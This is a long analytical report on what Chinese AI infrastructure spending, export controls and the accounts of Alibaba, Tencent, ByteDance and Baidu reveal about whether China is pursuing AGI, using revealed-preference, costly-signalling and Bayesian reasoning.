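# What Chinese AI Spending Shows About Whether China Is Pursuing AGI

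## China's AI spending and the question of its goal

Chinese companies, state-owned firms and local governments spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing equipment for artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts study this spending partly to judge whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most cognitive tasks. American officials and AI companies often describe a race between the United States and China to build it first. A serious attempt would need, above all, very large numbers of advanced chips, wired together and reserved for long periods to develop new models. The practical question is therefore whether Chinese actors are paying for what such an attempt would require.

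### Why analysts look past the speeches

Public statements about the goal are inconsistent. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, told a developer conference in September 2025 that AGI "now appears inevitable", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He described AGI as a stage on the way to artificial superintelligence, a system that surpasses people and improves itself, and presented Alibaba's three-year, 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) infrastructure plan as a step towards it. No major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before, according to *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the start-up DeepSeek, told prospective investors in May 2026 that AGI was a primary goal and that he would not chase short-term revenue, according to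 a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. He made the point to investors repeatedly, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Wu and Liang are exceptions, and that most Chinese developers talk less about AGI and more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Official policy has the same emphasis. In its "AI+" policy of August 2025, the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields ranging from crop breeding to elder care. The policy also supports "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", which both an AGI developer and an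 ordinary cloud company would want.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, is harder to interpret. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan devotes half a sentence to exploring development paths for 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or the more modest "general-purpose AI". One participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that the modest translation fits better. That reading has some precedent. ChinaTalk reports that after the Communist Party's Politburo used the phrase in 2023, a commentary in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can do several kinds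 of task, as opposed to specialised AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan described official signals on AGI as "tellingly sparse" but stressed that they exist. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reads the plan as favouring broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the most capable models.

Most of these speakers also had something to gain from what they said. Wu sells computing capacity, and he has justified AGI in commercial terms, arguing that because wages make up about half of world output, a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Liang was raising money. Officials may play down a race to avoid alarming Washington. Public remarks can also hurt the speaker, at least in China. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li,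 2026) reported that DeepSeek told investors in July 2026 that it was suspending its second funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with the United States went viral. The timing doesn't prove that the remarks caused the pause, but a founder who saw it would have reason to speak more carefully.

Spending is harder, or at least more expensive, to fake than stated goals. When ChinaTalk staged a written debate in early 2025 between a "believer" and a "skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI, much of the argument was about money and chips. The believer pointed to Alibaba's 380 billion yuan. The skeptic replied that this came to $17.5 billion a year, far less than Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent in 2024. The skeptic also noted that projects in an industry ministry funding round for AGI aimed for data centers with just 1,024 GPUs, the processors that run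 most AI. ChinaTalk thought the skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and added that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists".

### What the money buys

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that the American company Nvidia developed for video games. They suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Each GPU has fast memory beside it, and ordinary processors (CPUs) send it work. Cables and switches connect the servers so that chips in different racks can exchange results almost immediately. Alibaba (2025) says its newest network runs at up to 800 gigabits per second, twice the speed of the previous generation. The site also has data storage, power equipment and cooling. Operators often state a site's size as the power it can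 draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips and servers usually account for most of the cost.

Developers use this equipment, which they call compute, for two kinds of work. Training produces or improves a model, which is a very long list of numbers. Computers process huge quantities of data, measure the model's errors and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over, for weeks or months. Developers also do many smaller runs to test ideas before the final run, which produces the released model. Inference runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. More use requires more computation, so a company with a popular chatbot may need an enormous number of chips even if it isn't training anything ambitious. Many chips can do either job, which makes it hard to infer a company's goal from the chips it buys.

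The make of a chip used to hint at whether it was for training models or running them. Chinese developers generally trained on foreign chips and ran the finished models on domestic ones, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026), an article on Alibaba's November 2026 results. The make is now a weaker clue because Alibaba trains the next generation of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

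Training a frontier model, one that is at or near the world's highest capability when released, takes many chips in one place. Developers split the work across thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results before continuing, so a slow connection delays all of them. Developers can link several sites for one training run, but this is harder to do well. Scattered sites can handle inference because requests from different users are independent of one another.

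A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (The figure is a round one for illustration.) Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. In practice a big run might get 40% of that:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

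The run takes about a month with 100,000 chips and nearly eight years with 1,024, the number in the ministry's AGI projects. Using more chips can partly make up for slower ones, but it takes more electricity and cabling, and the chips spend more of their time on communication.

China uses a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips that differ in speed, so analysts convert the stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak arithmetic speed. For example, 100,000 chips that each run at 60% of the H100's peak make 60,000 H100e. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the unit for chips smuggled into China, among other things. The unit leaves out memory, network speed, software quality and how many hours a day the chips are busy. On some of these points, domestic Chinese chips probably compare worse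 with Nvidia's than their H100e figure would suggest.

### What capital expenditure leaves out

The spending figure analysts cite most is capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, buildings and land. It appeals to them in large part because listed companies report it regularly, but it overstates AI effort in some ways and understates it in others.

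Capex includes things that have little to do with AI, such as an online retailer's warehouses. It also rises when prices rise. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba attributed part of its capex growth in the third quarter of 2026 to more expensive chip components and part to buying more CPUs for AI agents. Quarterly totals also fluctuate. Alibaba's fell from 67.7 billion yuan to 50.5 billion between the second and third quarters, but 王 warns against reading the drop as a loss of resolve, since chips arrive and enter the accounts in batches.

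On the other hand, capex omits researchers' pay, electricity, data work and, usually, rented computing capacity. In a leaked transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors, which Momentum Works translated and DeepSeek has not confirmed, he says that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data. If so, a good part of DeepSeek's effort towards AGI would not appear in its capex.

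Leases are another gap, and a very large one for American companies. In February 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion in future data-center leases that five of them had signed but did not yet carry on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (2026). 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that Moody's put their leases that had yet to begin at $1 trillion as of mid-2026. In China, regional governments bear some of the cost by offering land, green electricity, subsidies and tax breaks. Moody's judges that these reduce what the companies themselves have to invest, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

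### Who is spending

Four internet companies do much of the buying. Alibaba runs online shopping sites and China's largest cloud business, develops the Qwen models and designs its own chips. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a big games business, and sells cloud services. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, is privately held, so estimates of its capex come mostly from press reports. Baidu operates a search engine, robotaxis and the Ernie models. Analysts use the term "hyperscalers" for companies like these that run very large data centers for their own services and for cloud customers.

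Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker, designs and supplies the Ascend chips, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's, and also operates its own AI data centers.

The start-ups are much smaller. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's trading firm, High-Flyer, which paid for all its work until DeepSeek took outside money in 2026. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. MiniMax, from Shanghai, builds models for text, video and speech. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the leading Chinese labs.

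The Chinese state also shapes AI spending in several ways. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build data centers as well as phone networks. Public and private spending can be closely linked: a China Unicom site in Qinghai reportedly gets about 72% of its AI chips from Alibaba's T-Head. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, steers where computing capacity goes. In August 2026 it discussed how to integrate that capacity with new power systems and communications networks, according to Caixin Global (2026). Local governments also sponsor data centers. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes them racing to build to hit official targets, often without regard to demand. A half-empty data center in a poor province may therefore reflect a local official's targets more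 than anyone's plans for AGI.

### American export controls

None of these buyers has had a free choice of chips since 2022. The United States limits what they can buy through export controls, and the rules have changed often. The main steps are these:

- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of chips above set limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. This cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
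- **October 2023.** The department dropped the link-speed test, which caught the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less arithmetic speed but strong memory.
- **December 2024.** The controls grew to cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools.
- **April to August 2025.** Washington halted sales of the H20 and then let them resume, in return for a share of the revenue.
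- **December 2025 to January 2026.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department wrote this into its rules. Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chip industry, as Brookings notes.
- **November 2026.** Since 19 November, data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is aimed at remote use: Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

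On the day the November rule took effect, Wu told investors that changing rules on computing might lead Alibaba to scale back its long-term building plans. Low spending may therefore reflect such rules rather than a lack of ambition.

Moody's forecast in September 2026 that China's leading technology companies would make about $140 billion in capital expenditures for the year, compared with more than $785 billion for the six largest American hyperscalers.

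## What spending can reveal about a goal, and the rival readings

Chinese companies may spend less than American ones because they have different goals, because they can't get the chips, or because they can't raise the money. Total spending alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Economists have a method for separating what people want from what they can afford, and political scientists have one for telling serious actors from bluffers. Both methods can be applied to data center spending, with some adjustment.

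### What a choice shows

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out what people prefer from what they buy, without asking them. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets and takes the first, she reveals that she prefers it. Economists call this revealed preference. If she couldn't afford the second basket, leaving it on the shelf is no evidence about her tastes.

With two goods at prices p₁ and p₂ and a budget m, the shopper can have any quantities x₁ and x₂ for which

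p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ m.

A shopper's purchase shows that she likes what she bought at least as well as anything else within her budget, but not how she ranks it against combinations of goods she couldn't afford. If a price rises, she may buy different things even though her tastes haven't changed.

Suppose the two goods are chips for training and chips for serving users. A Chinese company is limited both by its budget and by which chips can legally be sold to it. As an invented example, say it has $10 billion and wants 100,000 top chips for training but can get only 30,000. It buys those and spends the rest of the money on slower chips for its chatbot. Judging by its accounts, the company seems to care mostly about its chatbot. A company with no chip limit and no interest in AGI could have the same accounts.

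Much of the debate in ChinaTalk was about which options Chinese companies had. The believer said that they would build clusters of 100,000 GPUs if they had the chips. The skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several such clusters, but that they were scattered over small sites, many of them underused. Because those chips had many owners, no single company could have combined them, though the state might have been able to. The skeptic's figure is therefore better evidence about whether the state wanted such a cluster than about whether any one developer did.

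Money is a limit too. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Founders who need investors have a reason to say this, but independent research supports it. The research firm Rhodium Group studied 13 listed Chinese companies and found that revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8% of their AI infrastructure spending this year. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn as labs earn less* (2026).

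Spending choices also depend on beliefs about when and how AGI will arrive. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034 (*China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees*, 2026). Someone with that view could want AGI very much and still see no reason to build a giant cluster today. Others may expect to reach AGI by a different route. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local AGI initiatives that expose AI to real-world problems, and argues that this supports China's progress towards general AI. Officials who think this way would count spending on AI in factories and city services as AGI spending. Small training runs are therefore stronger evidence that China is not following American companies' route to AGI than that it is not pursuing AGI.

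### Why the right kind of cost matters

Political scientists met a similar problem in the study of war. States have reasons to lie about how hard they would fight, so their rivals discount what they say. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives an example. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, the other side learns nothing from an announcement that has no downside for the state making it, because a bluffer would make it too. An informative signal must be one that a less determined state might not want to send.

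A costly purchase is evidence of a goal only if the cost would deter buyers who lack that goal. A data center costs billions, but a cloud company with no interest in AGI would still buy one to rent out.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs up front, for example by mobilising troops. Alibaba's public promise of 380 billion yuan is somewhat like tying hands, since investors would notice a retreat. A policy brief on AI signals from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds installment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which an actor incurs at the start but may later recover.

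A data center fits the last description best. The more of its price the owner can recover from customers, the less the purchase shows about AGI. A large training run is closer to a sunk cost, because it uses months of chip time that the company could have sold and can't get back if the model disappoints. But if the company expects the model to pay for itself quickly, the run is still weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI.

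The analogy with war isn't exact, because armies sometimes mobilise in order to be seen, whereas companies mostly buy chips to use them. CSET notes that some signals are unintentional and that companies' interests may differ from their government's. This can make spending more trustworthy, since a buyer who isn't thinking about foreign analysts has no reason to mislead them. But a developer that uses smuggled chips, or fears tighter export controls, has a reason to look small. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a crisis in which a strong actor may choose to appear weak, so the absence of a costly signal doesn't prove weakness. Similarly, low visible spending is weak evidence of low ambition.

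### Putting numbers on the evidence

Both ideas come down to one comparison: how likely is this spending if the actor has the goal, and how likely is it otherwise? Bayes' rule turns the answer into a change in the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the actor has the goal) ÷ P(evidence if it does not)

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tried the rule on warnings of war. If troop movements to a border are twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. The analyst assumes each hypothesis in turn and judges only how well it predicts the evidence.

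This table is about an imaginary Chinese developer, and all its numbers are invented. Each row starts afresh from odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, that the developer is trying to build AGI soon.

| Evidence | Chance if it has the goal | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex doubles in a year | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% |
| One training run occupies 100,000 top chips for three months | 30% | 5% | 6 | 67% |
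| No such run, when chips are scarce | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 20% |
| No such run, when chips are plentiful | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 7% |

The doubling of capex is very weak evidence that a company wants AGI, because a company that only wanted cloud customers would probably have doubled its capex too. The giant run is unlikely even for a company that wants AGI, but it is far more unlikely for one that doesn't, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of those two probabilities. About ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the capex figure would move the odds as far as that one run. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* makes such comparisons easier by taking logarithms, so that the strengths of separate pieces of evidence add up.

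The last two rows show how much the export controls complicate the inference. The absence of the run is strong evidence against the goal if chips are plentiful, but weak evidence if they are scarce, because even a determined developer would probably not manage the run without enough chips.

The rule also explains why the same spending figures can leave two camps as far apart as before. Someone who starts at 80% moves to about 83% on the capex news, and someone who starts at 10% moves to about 12%. Both can say the figures are roughly what they expected.

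Zlotnick found several practical difficulties, and most of them recur with Chinese spending. One is that the alternative to a hypothesis can take several forms. Late in a crisis, he observed, troop movements may hardly change the odds of invasion, because by then the only believable alternative is heavy pressure on the smaller country, which would also involve moving troops. Similarly, a company not racing to AGI might once have had little interest in AI. Today such a company usually sells a great deal of AI, so it needs chips too. Even the giant run is weaker evidence against some alternatives. If a company that merely wanted to keep up with the leaders would do one 15% of the time, the ratio between racing and keeping up is only 2.

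Another difficulty is double counting, because a rise in capex, a large chip order and a new power contract may all come from the same data center. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 1.2, gives a combined factor of 1.73. If the second and third reports add nothing new, the correct factor is still 1.2.

Evidence about intentions also gets old, because governments can change their minds. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurances of summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, which could become outdated whatever they were worth when given. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, calls a version of this the "type shift" problem: a country's intentions may change with its personnel, or as great power comes within reach. Companies' intentions can change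 too. By June 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist was a former OpenAI researcher who wanted to build AGI, so Tencent's 2024 budget is not very good evidence of what the company wants now.

Finally, some events help cause a policy rather than reflect it. President Kennedy meant his warnings about missiles in Cuba to change Soviet plans, so treating them simply as a sign of those plans would have been a mistake. American export controls similarly change what Chinese companies can buy and may also change what Chinese leaders want.

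### Racing, but short of chips

On one reading, China wants AGI as much as American companies do and spends less on it only because it can't get enough chips. This view has had powerful supporters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says many in American policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. Policy then focused on denying China chips. OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". These beliefs are mostly about how much the winner would gain, which is a reason China might race but isn't evidence that it does.

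*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes a more detailed case from Chinese documents. Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which listed theories of general AI among its research aims. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023, the city announced that it would pool computing capacity from several clouds and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed in 2025 with a programme covering fields including brain-inspired and embodied AI. Johnson argues that wide deployment and frontier research are parts of one project, because deployment brings growth and political legitimacy while research brings a capability that no foreign government can cut off.

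This usefully corrects the idea that China must choose between the two, but it also makes Johnson's thesis very hard to test with spending, because both a factory-automation programme and a giant training cluster would fit it. Johnson counts the "AI+" targets for devices and agents as "applied AGI" and translates the disputed Chinese phrase as AGI throughout. A reader who translates it as "general-purpose AI" will find much less about AGI in the same documents.

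The chip shortage provides a better argument for the racing reading. ChinaTalk's believer pointed to the $47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund, since a country that wanted AGI but lacked chips would sensibly start by learning to make them. The skeptic answered that ordinary economic or military motives could explain the fund just as well. That seems right, and it puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning the fund is about as likely whether or not China is pursuing AGI.

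Some founders are also sincere about AGI, or at least consistent. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But the start-ups that talk most about AGI have much less money than the big internet companies.

### Diffusion and cloud revenue

A second group of analysts thinks that China mainly wants diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, services and government, and that Chinese companies mainly want to sell AI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He believes they want a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, science and much else. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted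 it was imminent.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise describes Chinese investment as narrower than American investment, with more of it going into manufacturing and consumer products. It names several Americans who think China may have the better plan, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations.

The best argument for this reading is probably that Beijing can evidently concentrate money and people on a technology, as in the semiconductor effort Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like", but has not visibly done so for AGI. According to ChinaTalk's skeptic, an earlier state AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. The Bank of China's 2025 plan was far larger, at 1 trillion yuan over five years, but it covered robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing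 as well as computing centers. The comparison with semiconductors is imperfect because leaders might regard chips as the first stage of an AGI effort, and a secret project would not show up.

Companies also have commercial reasons to spend modestly that don't depend on anyone's views about AGI. Reuters' *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a column from late 2025, describes them as a chain. Chinese businesses have been slow to buy cloud services, and the country accounts for only about a tenth of world cloud sales. About a dozen providers compete for those customers, partly by cutting prices. Alibaba cut the price of a Qwen model by 97%, and the next month ByteDance cut Doubao's by up to 63%. Weaker chips raise costs, because companies have to buy more of them for the same result. Profits stay low, shareholders expect less from AI, and companies have less reason to spend. Beijing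 adds to the caution by warning against "disorderly competition".

Only part of the column's argument has held up. Rhodium expects the 13 companies it studied to double their AI infrastructure spending in 2026, so thin profits have not kept budgets small. But Rhodium also found that AI labs earn back little of this spending, which suggests that thin profits are still a problem.

Companies may also spend more while cloud demand is weak if they expect it to rise. According to the DigiChina forum, cloud use is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, and the new five-year plan encourages public cloud services. A company that expects the gap to close has reason to build data centers now, even if it doesn't believe AGI is possible.

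One weakness of the diffusion reading, which its supporters largely acknowledge, is that a country racing to build AGI with too few chips would also work on efficiency. Brookings attributes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical products partly to necessity, since export controls and smaller budgets make it almost impossible to match American computing power. DeepSeek, whose founder says he wants AGI, is one of the companies best known for efficiency.

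It also isn't clear that China is ahead at diffusion, though it could be pursuing diffusion without leading at it. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But it also cites Microsoft figures from November 2025 that put use among working-age people at 15.4% in China and 26.3% in the United States.

### Staying close and keeping the option

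Alternatively, the big companies may not have decided whether to pursue AGI. On this reading, they stay near the frontier because their products need good models and because they want to be able to race later if AGI begins to look close. Few analysts defend this whole theory, but parts of it are common. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. The June 2026 article about Tencent's new scientist presented the appointment as a sign that Chinese companies might be moving towards the American path.

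An invented example shows the appeal of waiting. Suppose that leading the field costs $50 billion. Following costs $10 billion, and a follower that later decides to catch up must pay another $45 billion. If the company sees a 25% chance that catching up will be worthwhile, its expected cost as a follower is

$10 billion + 0.25 × $45 billion = about $21 billion,

less than half the cost of leading from the start. Followers can also learn from the leaders' expensive experiments. Some reportedly go further and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns, although Brookings doubts that these explain more than part of Chinese progress.

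The calculation assumes that building AGI second is still worthwhile. Many in Washington and Silicon Valley believe instead that the first company to build it will take nearly everything, in which case a company that waits would save money but miss most of the gains. Robin Li's old forecast that AGI would arrive in 2034 or later suggests a more relaxed view, at least at Baidu.

Export controls are also a problem for this strategy, because a company without chips can't use its option to race. A company that expected tighter rules might buy chips well before it needed them, and from outside this would look a lot like racing.

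### What each reading predicts

Different readings may fit different actors. DeepSeek could be racing, for example, while a provincial government wants only a busy data center. For any one actor, the readings' predictions differ most about what happens when a limit loosens and least about total spending, the figure that appears most often in the news. The predictions in the table are deduced from the readings, and supporters of each reading might dispute some of them.

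| | Racing, but short of chips | Diffusion and cloud revenue | Staying close, keeping the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total spending** | As high as chip supply and finance allow, even far ahead of revenue | Rises and falls with expected demand from users and cloud customers | Rises when rivals spend more, but stays well below the leaders |
| **Concentration of chips** | The best chips go to a few very large sites, even if other users go short | Many sites, placed near customers or cheap power | One or two sites large enough for a near-frontier run, with the rest spread out |
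| **Training share** | High; developers limit service to users in order to protect training | Low, and falling as use grows | Moderate, with jumps when a rival pulls ahead |
| **Size of training runs** | Close to the most that the available chips can support | Large enough for a competitive product, with a preference for cheap models | Behind the world's largest runs by a fairly steady gap |
| **Response to a loosened limit** | Most of the extra chips go quickly into larger runs | Most of the extra chips go to serving users, or replace worse chips | Companies buy a reserve, and runs grow only enough to keep up |

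## Company accounts: what Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu spend

Alibaba and Tencent both spent far more on equipment in mid-2026 than they had a year earlier, and Tencent's increase was much the larger. Their capital expenditure, in billions of yuan, was:

| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | 52.8 |
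| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 |

With the two quarters of each year added together, Alibaba's spending rose by about two-thirds and Tencent's more than quadrupled. Tencent's 81.4 billion yuan was about $12 billion. The two companies measure capex slightly differently, which affects comparisons between them but not the trend in each.

### Alibaba's pledge

In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, which 饶 notes is more than it had spent in the previous ten. Alibaba (2025) put its AI and cloud capex for the year to September 2025 at about 120 billion yuan. Roughly 70 billion of that came in the last two quarters, so the company was probably spending about 25 billion yuan a quarter when it made the pledge.

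To see how much of the pledge Alibaba has already spent, it is easiest to start with its financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* (2026) puts capex for that year at about 126 billion yuan. The company's own figures point to nearly the same amount. Alibaba (2026) reported that operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan over the year and that free cash flow was an outflow of 46.6 billion, so about 123 billion must have gone on equipment and similar assets. Adding the two quarters since then gives

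126 + 67.7 + 50.5 = about 244 billion yuan,

or 64% of the pledge after a little over half of the three years.

This total omits February and March 2025, which makes it slightly too low. But it may be too high overall, because it counts all capex, including whatever Alibaba spent on warehouses and delivery. If a tenth of the money went to warehouses and delivery, Alibaba would have spent about 220 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure, or 58% of the pledge, which is still a little ahead of schedule. Office buildings hardly affect the total, since Alibaba spent only about 18 million yuan on them in April–June 2026.

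If Alibaba kept spending at the average pace of the last two quarters, it would reach 380 billion yuan in the spring of 2027, most of a year early. Wu called the plan a bit conservative in November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. A year later he told investors that investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, despite the possible cut to Alibaba's longer-term plans.

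Alibaba (2026) attributed the 75% rise in April–June partly to the timing of its purchases, as well as to component prices and CPUs. For July–September, when capex was lower than in the previous quarter but 60% higher than a year earlier, it added that it was expanding computing capacity faster, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

### Tencent's late surge

A year earlier, Tencent seemed to be losing interest. Its capex in July–September 2025 was 24% lower than the about 17 billion yuan it spent in the same quarter of 2024. Its executives expected to spend less over the full year than they had forecast, but still more than in 2024, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). They also said that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own needs, but that supply limits were holding back sales to cloud customers, as iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex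 Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025) reports.

Tencent then spent 31.9 billion yuan in January–March 2026, 52.8 billion in April–June and a record 81.4 billion in July–September, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. That makes 166 billion yuan in nine months. Within a year, the 2025 figures had proved a very poor guide to Tencent's long-term ambitions.

In November 2026 James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors that quarterly cash spending had reached its peak. He expected it to fluctuate around that level through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Martin Lau, the company's president, said equipment would stay expensive through 2027, but he expected prices to drop substantially in 2028.

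Tencent could save a lot of money by waiting until 2028, when Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper. It is buying anyway, so its managers must think having the computers in 2026 and 2027 is worth the extra cost. A race to AGI could explain the hurry, but so could competition for customers. Lau said the spending was mainly meant to launch "AI-native" businesses, and one of these, the work assistant WorkBuddy, was already earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

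### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu spends the least of the four. Its capex in April–June 2026 was 11.4 billion yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to NextFin News. That was about five times its profit for the quarter.

ByteDance is private, and the public figures for it mostly cover planned spending. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) cites two unnamed people, who said that ByteDance had discussed a preliminary AI budget of 160 billion yuan for 2026 late in 2025, and had raised the plan to more than 200 billion by May 2026. One of them attributed the increase to both the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips.

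By September, ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion a year, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. That is about 475 billion yuan, more than twice the May figure. Dina does not name a source or a starting year, so it is probably best to treat the figure as the top of a range ByteDance was considering, not as a new budget for 2026.

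In August, NextFin News described ByteDance's spending pace as the most aggressive of the four. Tencent may have overtaken it since. If Tencent's last quarter is close to the level Mitchell described, its capex for 2026 will exceed 230 billion yuan. But ByteDance planned to spend "more than" 200 billion, and outsiders don't know how much it has spent.

### When a purchase enters the accounts

Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capex in July–September 2026 but paid out 65.1 billion for capex in those months. In the same quarter a year earlier, it recorded about 13 billion yuan and paid out 20 billion. Tencent's managers attributed the 2025 gap to its payment terms, which typically give it 60 days to pay server suppliers. A server that arrives in September counts as capex in that quarter, but Tencent pays for it in November.

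With 60-day terms and steady deliveries, Tencent would pay for about a third of a quarter's purchases in that quarter and the rest in the next. Its payments for July–September 2026 would then have been

⅔ × 52.8 + ⅓ × 81.4 = about 62 billion yuan,

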